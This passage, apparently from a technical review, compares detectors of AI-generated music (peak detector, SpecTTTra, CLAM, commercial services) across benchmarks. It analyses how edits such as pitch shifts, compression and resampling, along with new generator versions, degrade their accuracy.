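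These results are weaker evidence that musical structure helps detection than they appear. Based on the track counts and success rates in *SONICS*, SpecTTTra-α caught about 3,100 more of the 12,778 AI songs in the test set when given longer excerpts. About nine in ten of those came from a single Udio version whose clips last 32 seconds, so verses repeated minutes apart cannot explain most of the gain. SpecTTTra-α already caught 99% of songs from the Suno and Udio versions in its training data using five-second excerpts.

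A 32-second clip gives the network more evidence than a five-second one because it contains over six times as much audio. Silence may also have helped. The team padded short songs with silence to 120 seconds, so a 32-second clip became 73% silent. Human songs in the collection average 208 seconds and would seldom need padding. If most of the short songs in the training data were AI-generated, the network could have learned to associate silence with AI. Cutting human songs to 32 seconds and padding them in the same way would test this.

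### Ten thousand parameters against twenty million

The Deezer researchers also trained the peak detector on songs from SONICS. It detected every test track from the two generator versions in its training data, Suno v3.5 and one version of Udio. SpecTTTra's published score for both is also 100%. The peak detector correctly identified 99.97% of human tracks, compared with 99% for SpecTTTra. It has about 10,000 parameters in this experiment, compared with about 20 million for SpecTTTra.

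The two sets of scores cannot be compared fairly, as the Deezer researchers acknowledge in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*. For copyright reasons, SONICS does not include the audio of its human songs, so the researchers used FMA tracks, converted to 16 kHz, instead. The different human music also affects the scores for AI songs, because a classifier's boundary depends on both classes.

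The replacement also brings back the risk of shortcuts. FMA and SONICS differ in genre, recording quality and compression, and the AI songs in this experiment are not copies of the human ones. Subtracting the baseline removes much of the difference between genres, but traces of compression could remain in the fingerprint. The regular combs of weights that the detector learned for Suno are good evidence that it uses decoder peaks, but it may also use other cues.

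SpecTTTra probably relies on traces other than regularly spaced peaks. Its input is a mel spectrogram, which groups frequencies into bands that get wider as frequency rises, roughly as human hearing does. With 128 bands up to 8 kHz, the highest bands are more than 150 Hz apart, so the network cannot separate peaks there that are 50 or 86 Hz apart. The Deezer researchers also suspect that other traces explain some of its results.

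SpecTTTra's accuracy doesn't come from its size either. According to *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Cros Vila and colleagues matched or exceeded its performance on their own Suno and Udio tracks with much simpler classifiers. These used embeddings from CLAP, a network already trained to match sounds with written descriptions.

### CLAM and its benchmark

CLAM combines two pretrained networks of this kind, MERT (trained on music) and Wav2Vec2 (trained on speech). In *Melody or Machine*, Batra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) built it on the hypothesis that generators get the relation between the voice and the instruments slightly wrong. Both networks process the full mix, so CLAM does not need to separate the voice from the instruments.

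For each network, CLAM forms a weighted average of the outputs of all its layers and condenses the result into one embedding. A classifier uses the two embeddings together to decide whether the song is AI-generated. During training, a second objective, the triplet loss, applies only to human songs:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; d(a, p) - d(a, n) + m\right)$$

Here $a$ is a song's MERT embedding, $p$ is the same song's Wav2Vec2 embedding, $n$ is the Wav2Vec2 embedding of a different human song, $d$ is the squared distance between two embeddings and $m$ is a required margin. If $d$ is 0.4 for the matching pair $(a, p)$ and 0.9 for the mismatched pair $(a, n)$, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is zero. If $d$ is only 0.5 for the mismatched pair, the loss is 0.1, and training pulls the matching embeddings together and pushes the mismatched ones apart.

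Batra and colleagues tested CLAM on their own benchmark, MoM, which has 130,435 songs totaling 6,665 hours. Its 65,475 human songs include 17,504 cover versions, added to give the detector more natural variation in performance and arrangement. Unlike SONICS, MoM uses entirely different generators or versions for training and testing. Its AI songs also sound better, and in blind comparisons listeners on average preferred those from Riffusion and Udio to the human songs.

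| Detector on MoM | F1 |
|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 alone | 0.846 |
| MERT alone | 0.853 |
| SpecTTTra-α | 0.869 |
| CLAM without the triplet loss | 0.875 |
| CLAM | 0.925 |

On SONICS, where there is little room for improvement, CLAM scored 0.993 and SpecTTTra 0.972.

Two networks together scored about two points higher than the better one alone, and the triplet loss added five more. These gains support the training method but not necessarily the hypothesis about voices and instruments, because both networks process the whole mix and CLAM never compares an isolated voice with its accompaniment. The triplet loss trains CLAM to match two descriptions of the same human recording, so any trace that disturbs one description more than the other could reveal an AI song. A test on instrumental music, which has no voice to mismatch, would help settle whether the hypothesis is right.

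### MUSEBENCH

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each team uses its own tracks. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 11 detectors on the same dataset, MUSEBENCH. Of its 361,166 tracks, 19,903 are human-made, about half of them songs with vocals and half instrumentals from the music platform Jamendo. Ten AI systems generated another 179,224. The rest, mostly edited versions of the AI tracks, are for other experiments.

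Liu and colleagues matched the AI music to the human music through captions. Software described every ten seconds of each human track, and a language model merged these descriptions into one caption of at most 300 characters. Eight generators each made one track per caption. For Suno and Udio, the researchers reused 10,000 songs each from SONICS, which were made with old versions of the two services.

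The captions make it harder for detectors to rely on genre, but they do not control the technical properties of the files. Liu and colleagues gave the detectors excerpts sampled at 48 kHz, so a network could recognise many AI tracks by the frequency at which their spectrum ends, which is 16 kHz for MusicGen and probably 8 kHz for Suno and Udio.

Nine of the detectors are research models. Liu and colleagues trained them on 70% of the tracks, used 20% for validation and tested on the remaining 10%, with one ten-second excerpt per track. They tested the two commercial detectors, Ircam Amplify and Resemble AI, through the companies' own services on a smaller set of 4,500 AI and 1,990 human tracks. These are the results on unedited music:

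| Detector | Input | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | Spectrogram | 88 million | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet18 | Spectrogram | 11 million | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt | Spectrogram | 28 million | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ViT | Spectrogram | 17 million | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| SpecTTTra | Spectrogram | 17 million | 99.5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
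| Peak detector | Spectral fingerprint | 4,000 | 97.6% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| M5 | Waveform | 0.4 million | 94.3% | 9.9% | 1.4% |
| RawNet2 | Waveform | 8 million | 82.3% | 31.6% | 3.8% |
| Bispectral classifier | Hand-picked features | 0.2 million | 68.9% | 27.4% | 34.7% |
| Ircam Amplify | Not public | Not public | 81.0% | 9.0% | 28.9% |
| Resemble AI | Not public | Not public | 46.9% | 70.8% | 35.3% |

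The perfect scores include no false alarms on about 1,990 human tracks, but a test of that size can't rule out a false positive rate as high as 0.15% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that received 90,000 human tracks a day would wrongly flag about 135 of them.

The gap between spectrogram and waveform networks matches an earlier experiment by Afchar and colleagues, in which a network did worse on raw waveforms than on STFT magnitudes. Waveform networks have to learn to separate frequencies themselves, and RawNet2 came from speech research.

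MUSEBENCH also allows a fair comparison between SpecTTTra and the peak detector, since both were trained on the same tracks. SpecTTTra was 1.9 points ahead, but the gap narrowed when Liu and colleagues used 30-second excerpts, which raised the peak detector to 99.1% and SpecTTTra to 99.8%. Longer excerpts help the peak detector in particular because averaging over three times as many windows blurs the notes more while the peaks stay in place. The longer test left out JASCO and Mustango, whose clips are too short. This did not make the test easier, since the peak detector had missed less than 1% of their tracks.

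The peak detector was also the fastest of the nine, at 0.063 milliseconds per track on a high-end graphics processor. SpecTTTra took 0.28 milliseconds and AST took 4.25. A platform could use a fast detector to screen every upload and a slower one to check the doubtful cases, which is close to what Liu and colleagues recommend.

Most of the peak detector's errors on ten-second excerpts came from Google's Lyria RealTime, where it missed 15.6%. It missed only 3.6% of tracks from Riffusion, although the theory of upsampling peaks does not cover systems of that kind. The regression must have learned some other regular feature of the fingerprint, perhaps the frequency where the spectrum ends, even though the detector was designed to target peaks.

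Liu and colleagues label this detector "Deezer" and describe the method as part of the company's deployed system. Oh (2026) cautions in *ArtifactBench* that the public research code is not Deezer's production detector, so the 97.6% should not be taken as a measure of the system Deezer uses.

Ircam Amplify's recall was 71.1% overall but varied widely by generator. It caught every MusicGen and Suno track and missed 93.2% of Riffusion's, 79.2% of Lyria RealTime's and 30.4% of Udio's. Suno and Udio contributed 250 tracks each, and the other eight generators contributed 500 each. A streaming service that receives mostly Suno songs would see far fewer misses. The commercial detectors were at a disadvantage because, unlike the other nine detectors, they had not been trained on MUSEBENCH's training tracks.

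The precision figures in the paper are less informative because they depend on the proportion of AI tracks in the test set. Ircam Amplify's precision of 98.6% matches its error rates only if there are nine AI tracks for every human one. With equal numbers of each, the same error rates would give 89%. Resemble AI, which mainly detects fake speech, has a precision of 89.2% even though it flagged human tracks at a higher rate than AI ones. In a collection that is 90% AI-generated, a program that flagged every track would have a precision of 90%.

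### Three detectors on unfamiliar tracks

Oh ran the published versions of the peak detector, SpecTTTra and CLAM on the same 579 tracks, without retraining them. The AI tracks came from the AIME collection and additional Suno and Udio songs. The human tracks came from FMA and a set of web recordings chosen to be difficult. None of the tracks came from SONICS or MoM, the benchmarks on which SpecTTTra and CLAM had done so well.

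The peak detector's AUC was 0.761, while SpecTTTra (0.299) and CLAM (0.284) did worse than guessing. Near-perfect scores on a team's own collection are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on other music. However, this test set is small and uses its own selection of difficult recordings, so it cannot measure average performance on a platform.

Oh's results also show that F1 can be high even when a detector fails. At its standard threshold, CLAM flagged 88.9% of the AI tracks and 94.2% of the human ones. Its F1 still works out at about 0.81, because three-quarters of the tracks were AI-generated. Flagging every track would have given an F1 of 0.86.

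Oh's ArtifactNet was the best detector in this comparison, with an AUC of 0.982. Oh removed exact copies of ArtifactNet's training tracks from the test and set the thresholds on separate data. But ArtifactNet produced no valid score for 17 tracks, all of them human-made, judging by the error rates. The comparison excludes these tracks for every detector. If they count as false alarms, ArtifactNet's false positive rate rises from 2.9% to 13.5%.

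## What ordinary editing does to detection

Most of the tracks in these tests came straight from a generator or a music archive, but songs that circulate online have usually been edited or converted. People speed them up for dance edits, shorten them for videos and save them in whatever format an app uses. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* gives the examples of nightcore, a genre built on sped-up songs, and TikTok, where users change a song's speed to fit a video. Someone who wants to hide a track's origin can use the same edits.

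### What each kind of edit does to the peaks

Playing a recording faster or slower multiplies every frequency by the same factor. At 0.84 of the original speed, a peak at 8 kHz moves to 6.72 kHz and a peak at 11.2 kHz moves to 9.41 kHz. The peak detector has a separate weight for every frequency step of about 2.7 Hz, so the two peaks move 476 and 666 steps away from the weights learned for them. Some of the weights at the new frequencies are negative, so a peak there counts as evidence of human music.

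Pitch-shifting software changes a song's pitch but keeps its length. The usual method stretches or squeezes the song in time at constant pitch, then changes its speed to restore the original length. The speed change moves the spectral peaks, while the time stretch keeps them in place but changes their strength, probably because the software rebuilds the sound from STFT windows with new phases. A faint tone that shares a frequency step with a louder note gets phases that suit the note, which smears the tone.

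Lossy compression can remove the spectral peaks that a detector looks for. An MP3 encoder rounds the strength of each frequency component, more coarsely where louder sounds nearby will hide the error. If it stores strengths in steps of 4 units, a peak with a strength of 1.5 rounds to zero. The same peak may survive in a quieter moment, when the encoder uses finer steps, so a detector that averages over a long excerpt can still find it.

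Added noise hides peaks more evenly. A peak with twice the power of the frequencies around it is 3 dB high. Noise with three times the power of those surroundings changes the ratio from 2:1 to 5:4, lowering the peak to about 1 dB. Fluctuations in the noise also produce small bumps. Averaging over more windows smooths them out but cannot restore the peak's height.

Equalisation and loudness changes mostly leave the peaks in place. In decibels, an equaliser adds a smooth curve to the spectrum, and that curve is nearly flat across a few neighbouring frequency steps. The earlier example had levels of 31, 30, 34, 29 and 28 dB and a fingerprint of 1, 0, 5, 1 and 0. If an engineer raises that part of the spectrum by 6 dB, the levels become 37, 36, 40, 35 and 34, and the fingerprint stays the same. Reverberation is also a filter, so a steady tone keeps its frequency and becomes a little stronger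 or weaker.

Resampling can mean two things. A speed change resamples the audio and then plays it at the old rate, which shifts every frequency. Converting a file to a lower sampling rate and playing it at that new rate keeps the song's speed and pitch but removes everything above half the new rate, including any peaks there.

### "Real" as the default answer

Afchar and colleagues tested these effects on their six-layer network, which they had trained on human tracks and decoded copies without any of these edits. They edited both the copies and the human tracks, using a low bitrate for compression. The table gives the percentage of tracks that the network still classified correctly, with a range where they tested several bitrates or settings of the same decoder.

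| Edit | Encodec copies | DAC copies | Griffin-Lim copies | Musika copies | Human tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7–100.0 | 99.3–99.7 | 99.8–100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Equalisation | 95.1–97.4 | 91.7–93.9 | 96.6–98.0 | 97.8 | 99.7 |
| Reverberation | 95.9–97.7 | 93.7–96.0 | 91.2–94.1 | 87.2 | 99.7 |
| Time stretch | 72.5–76.4 | 79.1–84.4 | 72.2–83.4 | 76.5 | 99.4 |
| Pitch shift | 1.1–1.2 | 1.7–3.1 | 97.5–99.3 | 96.4 | 99.4 |
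| White noise | 23.0–34.9 | 50.3–58.0 | 11.9–19.5 | 16.9 | 99.9 |
| MP3 | 7.0–57.0 | 44.3–69.7 | 41.3–92.4 | 49.4 | 99.3 |
| AAC | 0.8–12.7 | 2.9–7.5 | 26.7–56.9 | 40.7 | 99.7 |
| Opus | 8.9–15.3 | 8.3–8.8 | 55.0–90.1 | 63.4 | 99.5 |

Most of these results fit the mechanism. Equalisation and reverberation do little harm to detection, time stretching does some, and pitch shifting severely harms it for Encodec and DAC. Afchar and colleagues wrote that they did not know why the network withstood time stretching, equalisation and reverberation. The likely reason, based on later work on upsampling peaks, is that all three leave the peaks at their original frequencies.

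By contrast, pitch shifting hardly affected detection of the Griffin-Lim and Musika copies, so the network must recognise them by something that does not depend on exact frequencies. Phase errors are a good candidate for Griffin-Lim, since they are audible at any pitch. Musika's decoder also builds its sound from a spectrogram, although its copies have clear upsampling peaks too.

AAC hurt detection more than MP3 did for every kind of copy. Opus hurt it more than MP3 for the DAC copies but less for Musika's, and its effect on the Encodec and Griffin-Lim copies depended on the decoder's setting. The network had been trained on MP3s but not on the other two formats. That may explain the AAC result, though Afchar and colleagues did not test this. It does not explain why Opus sometimes hurt detection less than MP3.

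Accuracy on human music stayed at or above 99.3% after every edit, but accuracy on Encodec and DAC audio fell to between 1% and 3% after a pitch shift. Random guessing would give about 50% on both, so the network was instead labelling almost everything human. Afchar and colleagues concluded that it detects traces of particular decoders and labels audio "real" when it finds none. They think training favours this strategy because recognising a few decoders is much simpler than learning what all human music has in common.

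The overall accuracy figures make the detector look more reliable than it is. Accuracy on pitch-shifted audio is 66.6%, but human tracks make up half of that average, and almost all the correct results on the other half come from three of the nine kinds of copy.

A verdict of "human" is therefore much weaker evidence after an edit than before it. Without editing, the network labelled 0.3% of the copies made with Encodec at its highest bitrate as human, along with 99.7% of human tracks, so that verdict cut the odds that a track was such a copy by a factor of about 330. After pitch shifting, it labelled 98.8% of those copies and 99.4% of human tracks as human, and the verdict left the odds almost unchanged. To interpret the verdict, a reader needs to know whether the track has been edited, and usually doesn't.

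Afchar and colleagues also warn against reading the network's output as a percentage of AI content. A score of 2% can mean that the music is human, that an edit has hidden the traces, or that the network was not trained on the decoder that produced the music.

The default also undermines screening every upload with a fast detector and sending only the doubtful cases to a slower one, because the fast detector classifies edited AI tracks as human rather than doubtful.

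### Which detectors fail on which edits

The MUSEBENCH tests compare many designs on the same edits. Liu and colleagues edited only AI-generated tracks, about 17,900 for each kind of edit, and counted how many each research detector took for human. None of these detectors had trained on the edited versions. The compression was lighter than in the earlier experiment, and a single category combined changes of pitch and of speed. For the two commercial detectors, which charge for access, the researchers used 300 tracks per kind of edit. These are the percentages of AI tracks missed:

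| Detector | Unedited | MP3 | Equalisation | Loudness | Pitch and speed | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak detector | 2.8 | 12.3 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 93.6 | 19.6 |
| AST | 0.0 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet18 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 11.3 | 5.2 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 0.4 |
| ViT | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 19.9 | 0.8 |
| SpecTTTra | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 0.9 |
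| M5 | 1.4 | 15.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 26.2 | 2.1 |
| RawNet2 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Ircam Amplify | 28.9 | 63.6 | 41.6 | 41.9 | 42.1 | 46.2 |

The peak detector behaves almost exactly as the mechanism predicts. It missed 93.6% of tracks after changes of pitch and speed, but only 5% to 12% after loudness changes, equalisation or compression, including the AAC and OGG Vorbis formats. Adding the same number of decibels everywhere cannot alter the fingerprint, so the small rise in missed tracks after loudness changes might come from clipping or the extra round of saving.

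Networks that use coarser spectrograms handled changes in pitch and speed much better. ConvNeXt, ViT and SpecTTTra work from spectrograms that the researchers shrank to 128 by 128 values, in which the frequency bands near 8 kHz are a couple of hundred hertz apart. Individual peaks don't show up at that resolution, so these networks have to rely on broader features, which change little when the whole spectrum shifts slightly. They missed between 17% and 20% of tracks after these edits, against 94% for the peak detector.

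Two detectors with nearly perfect scores on clean music can have opposite weaknesses. Changes in pitch or speed and added noise hardly affected AST, but it missed a quarter of AI tracks after MP3 compression, which did not affect ConvNeXt, ViT or SpecTTTra. Running two designs together would cover more edits than either alone, but it would also produce more false alarms unless both wrongly flag the same human tracks.

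Liu and colleagues edited no human music for this test, so a low miss rate does not show that a detector can still tell AI music from human music after editing. AST missed no AI tracks with added noise, but a detector that labeled every noisy track as AI would also miss none. The earlier experiment by Afchar and colleagues is more informative on this point because they applied the same edits to human tracks.

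The figures for Ircam Amplify are less certain. With 300 tracks, a miss rate of 42% could easily be six points too high or too low. The service's miss rate on unedited tracks also varied widely between generators, so a slightly different mix of generators in the edited sample would shift the result. The jump to 63.6% for MP3 is probably too large for these effects to explain, but they might fully explain the rise after a loudness change.

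Someone who deliberately computes small changes to the audio to fool a particular network can defeat it almost completely. However, Liu and colleagues found that these changes transferred only weakly to networks with a different kind of input.

### A commercial detector and a lower sampling rate

In *The AI Music Arms Race*, an independent team (Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues, 2025) found a weakness of this kind when it tested a commercial detector on music from Suno and Udio. The team assembled 30,000 full tracks, about 1,770 hours of music. A third were human recordings from the Million Song Dataset, which is mostly Western popular music. The rest were songs that Suno and Udio users had generated and released, so they are closer to what people upload than songs that researchers generate from templates.

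Cros Vila's doctoral thesis, *Perspectives on AI and Music* (2025), reports on classifiers that her team trained on CLAP embeddings. They first classify a track as AI-generated or human, then identify which of the two services made the AI-generated ones. The best of them reached an F1 of 0.969 on AI music and 0.935 on human music. Ircam Amplify's detector did better on unedited tracks, with F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.976, although it flagged 4.7% of the human recordings as AI-generated. The published version of SpecTTTra misclassified 75.3% of Udio's tracks as human.

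Then the researchers lowered the sampling rate of the AI tracks. The songs kept their speed and pitch and lost only their highest frequencies, but Ircam Amplify's detector began to classify them as human-made. The researchers describe the system as "easily fooled" by this change. Other detectors in the comparison also misclassified the tracks.

Removing treble made Suno's tracks look less artificial to the detectors, although Cros Vila found that these tracks already have less high-frequency energy than human ones. If the detectors had used a dull sound as evidence of AI, the tracks should have looked more artificial. The detectors were probably using some finer detail in the part of the spectrum that was removed. This could be upsampling peaks, or compression traces that differ because the human recordings came from YouTube and the AI tracks from the services themselves. Cros Vila treats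 the result as a sign that detectors rely on accidental differences between the two classes.

The team used songs from only two services, and none of its detectors caught more than 24% of the music from a third, Boomy.

### Music under speech

Detection is harder for broadcasters and the companies that collect royalties from them, because music on television often plays for a few seconds under someone talking. *AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (López-Ayala, Cabello and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set for this situation, with 3,294 one-minute excerpts.

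They started with 476 human-made production tracks, the kind of background music that programme makers license, and had Suno v3.5 continue each one, so that every human track had an AI counterpart in the same style with similar instruments. They mixed both versions with speech from real television, and took the length of each musical passage and the balance between voice and music from an annotated collection of broadcasts.

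The team tested four detectors that work on five-second windows. Three were the published versions of SpecTTTra. The fourth was a small convolutional network trained on 27 hours each of human music and music from Suno v3.5, the same generator used in the test. It had scored 99.97% on its own test data.

In one experiment the researchers varied only the loudness of the speech. With no speech, the convolutional network again scored 99.97% and the SpecTTTra versions about 93%. Speech 30 dB below the music, at about a thirtieth of its amplitude, is almost imperceptible, yet it lowered every detector's score by about 10%. This is probably because traces of generation are easiest to find in the quiet parts of the spectrum, where even a faint voice and the background noise in its recording are louder than the traces. As the speech grew louder, the convolutional network lost accuracy fastest.

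In another experiment, López-Ayala and colleagues shortened the music and filled the rest of the window with silence. The convolutional network lost less than 10% with only one second of music, while two of the SpecTTTra versions had dropped to 72% at two seconds. They conclude that SpecTTTra depends more on long-range context. But some of the loss may come from the silence, since a window more than half empty looks unlike ordinary music.

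The full test combined short passages, speech and changes from one to the other. These are the F1 scores for two versions of SpecTTTra and the convolutional network, in percent:

| Passage | SpecTTTra-α | SpecTTTra-γ | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music alone | 88.5 | 88.9 | 63.1 |
| Music in the foreground | 84.4 | 84.4 | 33 |
| Music and speech about equal | 61.7 | 55.8 | 13.6 |
| Music in the background | 54.3 | 46.9 | 13.4 |
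| Music faint in the background | 47.0 | 33.2 | 3 |
| Overall | 57.6 | 61.1 | 27.6 |

The best overall score, 61.1%, is worse than it sounds, because half of the music in the test is AI-generated and a program that labelled every musical passage "AI" would have an F1 of 67% on those passages. The overall scores also don't reliably show which version of SpecTTTra is better, since α matched or beat γ wherever speech and music overlapped but had a lower overall score.

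The convolutional network's F1 of 27.6% is consistent with answering "real" by default. If every passage it flagged was AI-generated, that score would mean it found only 16% of the AI music. Speech cannot be the only cause, because the network also fell to 63.1% on passages of music alone. Those passages last 8.5 seconds on average, and the detectors judged each second by averaging over all the windows that contain it, so speech from before and after the passage affected many of the decisions. The researchers also saved the mixes at a reduced sampling rate, which Cros Vila found is enough to mislead some detectors.

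### A detector that searches for the speed change

Of all these edits, a change of speed has the simplest effect on the spectrum, since every peak moves by the same factor. Researchers from École Centrale de Lyon and Deezer used this regularity in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. They put the spectral fingerprint on a logarithmic frequency axis, where multiplying becomes adding. For a speed factor $\alpha$ and a peak at frequency $f$,

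$$\log_2(\alpha f) = \log_2 f + \log_2 \alpha$$

The added term does not depend on $f$, so the whole pattern slides along the axis without changing shape. The new fingerprint has 1,920 steps per octave, that is, per doubling of frequency. At a speed of 0.84, the shift is $1920 \times \log_2 0.84 \approx -483$ steps. The peak that moved from 8 kHz to 6.72 kHz and the one that moved from 11.2 kHz to 9.41 kHz have both moved 483 steps down. On the ordinary axis they had moved by different amounts. (The paper gives the factor for frequencies as $1/\alpha$ in its derivation, but its formula for where the match should appear uses $\alpha$, which is correct for a recording that plays $\alpha$ times as fast.)

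The detector needs only one learned pattern of weights, $w$, which it slides along the fingerprint $x$. At each shift $k$ it multiplies the two and adds up the products. It keeps the largest sum, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result to a probability with the function $\sigma$ used in logistic regression:

$$z_k = \sum_f w_f\, x_{f+k}, \qquad p = \sigma\left(\max_k z_k + b\right)$$

A pattern that matches two peaks two steps apart can have weights 1, 0 and 1. On a fingerprint of 0, 4, 0, 3, 0, 0, its four possible positions give sums of 0, 7, 0 and 3, so the score is the largest sum, 7, at the second position. If the song plays at a different speed and its fingerprint becomes 0, 0, 4, 0, 3, 0, the sums are 4, 0, 7 and 0. The score is still 7, and the match has moved one step.

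That position also shows how much someone changed the speed. On Suno v5, the detector's estimate of the speed factor was off by 0.0004 on average, about one step on the logarithmic axis. A reviewer could use the estimate to restore a flagged track to its original speed and check whether the peaks line up with those of the generator.

Training rewards the detector for correctly deciding whether a track is AI-generated, as usual, and also for placing the best match at the shift that corresponds to the known speed change. Without this second objective, the weights near the ends of the pattern shrank towards zero, because the usual objective adjusts the pattern only at the single best position.

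The team trained and tested its detector on 30-second excerpts and compared it with its own version of the older peak detector. These are the results for Suno v5:

| Training tracks | Test tracks | Older peak detector, AUC | F1 | Speed-invariant detector, AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | Unedited | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Unedited | Speed-changed | 0.745 | 0.008 | 0.986 | 0.732 |
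| Speed-changed | Speed-changed | 0.817 | 0.675 | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| Speed-changed | Unedited | 0.946 | 0.885 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

The older and newer detectors perform equally well on unedited music. On speed-changed music, the older detector, trained on unedited tracks, had an F1 of 0.008, which means it caught about 0.4% of the AI tracks. When both were trained on speed-changed tracks, the newer detector reached an F1 of 0.986 and the older one reached 0.675.

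Searching over thousands of shifts could have caused more false alarms, because a human track could resemble the pattern by chance at any one of them. For Suno v5, however, the detector was still right 98.9% of the time when it flagged a speed-changed track.

Speed changes still reduce the detector's accuracy, although it is designed to be invariant to them. When trained only on unedited tracks, it had an F1 of 0.732 on speed-changed music. Together with its precision of 0.993, this implies that it caught about 58% of the AI tracks. One reason is that the detector analyses only 5 to 16 kHz, about 3,200 steps on the logarithmic axis, so a shift of 483 steps pushes 15% of the pattern out at one end. The best match is then weaker than it was in training, and more tracks fall below the threshold.

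The gain from training on speed-changed tracks also depends on the generator. This training raised F1 from 0.782 to 0.983 for Suno v3.5, but only from 0.842 to 0.855 for Udio. For both generators, the detector could use only the band from 1 to 7 kHz, where melody interferes more, and Udio's peaks are less regular to begin with.

The detector can undo the frequency change from pitch shifting, but not the damage that the accompanying time stretching does to the peaks. On pitch-shifted Suno v5 tracks, the AUC was 0.963 but F1 was only 0.279. Given the precision, this means the detector caught about 16% of the AI tracks. The AUC stayed high because AI tracks still mostly scored higher than human tracks, but most of them scored below the detection threshold.

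The team suggests choosing a new threshold or also training on pitch-shifted tracks. But a lower threshold would apply to every upload, because nobody tells the platform which tracks have been pitch-shifted. Human tracks that scored below the old threshold could then score above the new one, and an AUC of 0.963 isn't enough to work out how many.

The team did not test equalisation, changes in dynamic range or compression. It trained on only three generators and says the detector does not generalise to others without retraining.

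### Training on edited copies

The obvious alternative is to train the detector on edited tracks. Afchar and colleagues reported that further training on the edits in their experiment reliably restored high accuracy for their six-layer network. They did not base their case on this result, arguing that some manipulation will always be missing from the training data.

Training the older peak detector on speed-changed tracks helped too little to justify the harm to its results on unedited music. It raised F1 on speed-changed Suno v5 music from 0.008 to 0.675 but lowered it on unedited music from 0.998 to 0.885. Precision on unedited music fell from 99.9% to 84.9%. If the test set had equal numbers of AI and human tracks, as the dataset did, the retrained detector flagged about 16% of unedited human recordings as AI.

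The peak detector fails after training on many speeds because its weights are tied to fixed frequencies. The training copies contain the 8 kHz peak at thousands of different frequencies, and no single set of weights can fit them all. Training therefore spreads the positive weights across the band, and the detector responds to almost any narrow peak, including those in human music. A convolutional network has far more parameters and can learn several versions of a trace, so the peak detector's failure is not evidence against training on edited copies in general.

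The paper on the speed-invariant detector reports not using this kind of training, because it covers only a discrete set of edits and has to be revisited for each new one. Yet the detector performed best when trained on speed-changed tracks, which raised its F1 from 0.732 to 0.986. The design and the training seem to work together. The logarithmic axis lets one pattern serve for every speed, and the edited tracks teach the detector how much speed changes weaken the match.

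Afchar et al. and Liu et al. applied a single kind of edit to each track, but a song in a short video may be played at a different speed, overlaid with a voice and compressed twice. A detector trained to handle each edit separately may still fail on the combination, because a peak weakened by one edit is more easily lost in the next.

### Using the words instead

Edits that disrupt a song's spectrum, such as modest changes of speed or pitch, leave the lyrics largely intelligible. *AI-Generated Song Detection via Lyrics Transcripts* (2025) describes a detector that transcribes the singing with speech-recognition software, then uses a classifier designed for written text to judge whether a language model wrote the words. The best version combined Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model, with text embeddings, and worked across genres and languages. It was more robust than detectors of audio traces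 when the researchers altered the sound and when they tested other music generators.

However, this approach detects machine-written lyrics rather than AI-generated audio. It can flag a human band performing machine-written lyrics, and it will probably miss an AI-generated song with human-written lyrics. About one in eight of the AI songs in SONICS have human-written lyrics. The approach also doesn't work on instrumental music, which has no lyrics to transcribe.

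## New generators and the need to retrain

Editing weakens or moves the traces that a detector has learned from the sound itself, whereas a new decoder can replace them with different ones. The lyrics-based detector avoids this problem because a song's words do not depend on the decoder, although new language models may write lyrics differently.

### Peaks in the wrong places

The peak detector's weights are tied to fixed frequencies, so it recognises a new decoder only if that decoder leaves peaks where earlier ones did. Between 5 and 16 kHz, DAC has 127 possible peaks, but only two, near 8,699 and 13,351 Hz, are within half a frequency step (1.3 Hz) of a possible Encodec peak. A detector trained only on Encodec would ignore the other 125 or count them as evidence of human music.

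Afchar and colleagues trained their six-layer network from scratch nine times, each time on human tracks and the copies from one decoder setting, and tested each version on the copies from all nine settings. The network transferred well within a codec family, for example from Encodec at 24 kbps to Encodec at 3 and 6 kbps. The decoder turns codes into sound the same way at each of these bitrates and only receives a different number of codes. Between families, accuracy was almost always near 0%, because the network again classified the copies as human by default.

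Further training on a new decoder restored high accuracy, as it had for edits, but the detector will need retraining when the next generator appears. Afchar and colleagues therefore compare detection to antivirus software, which needs regular updates.

Two versions of one commercial product can differ as much as two codecs. In *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, the peak detector caught every test track from the Udio version it was trained on but only 39.83% of tracks from Udio 32, a version that makes 32-second clips. SpecTTTra, which had not trained on Udio 32 either, has a published score of 96% on it.

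SpecTTTra may get part of that score from the silence that pads short clips. Du, Li and He (2026), in *IncrementDET*, trained SpecTTTra on 120-second inputs from a collection in which five generators made only 10-second clips. It flagged 0.5% of human tracks as AI-generated, but when the researchers cut the same tracks to ten seconds and padded them with silence, it flagged all of them. They used their own trained copy, so this does not prove that the published SpecTTTra relies on silence, but it makes the 96% hard to interpret.

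SpecTTTra also failed on a newer version of a generator it had been trained on. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, the released model's F1 score was 0.965 on Suno v3.5 but 0.360 on Suno v5. Given the model's precision, the v5 score implies that it caught about 23% of the v5 tracks. In *Beyond Artifacts*, Han and colleagues found a nearly identical rate of 22.9% on 400 other v5 songs. However, SpecTTTra caught 88.1% of the Suno v5.5 songs in their test, so a newer version is not always harder to detect.

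### Leaving one generator out

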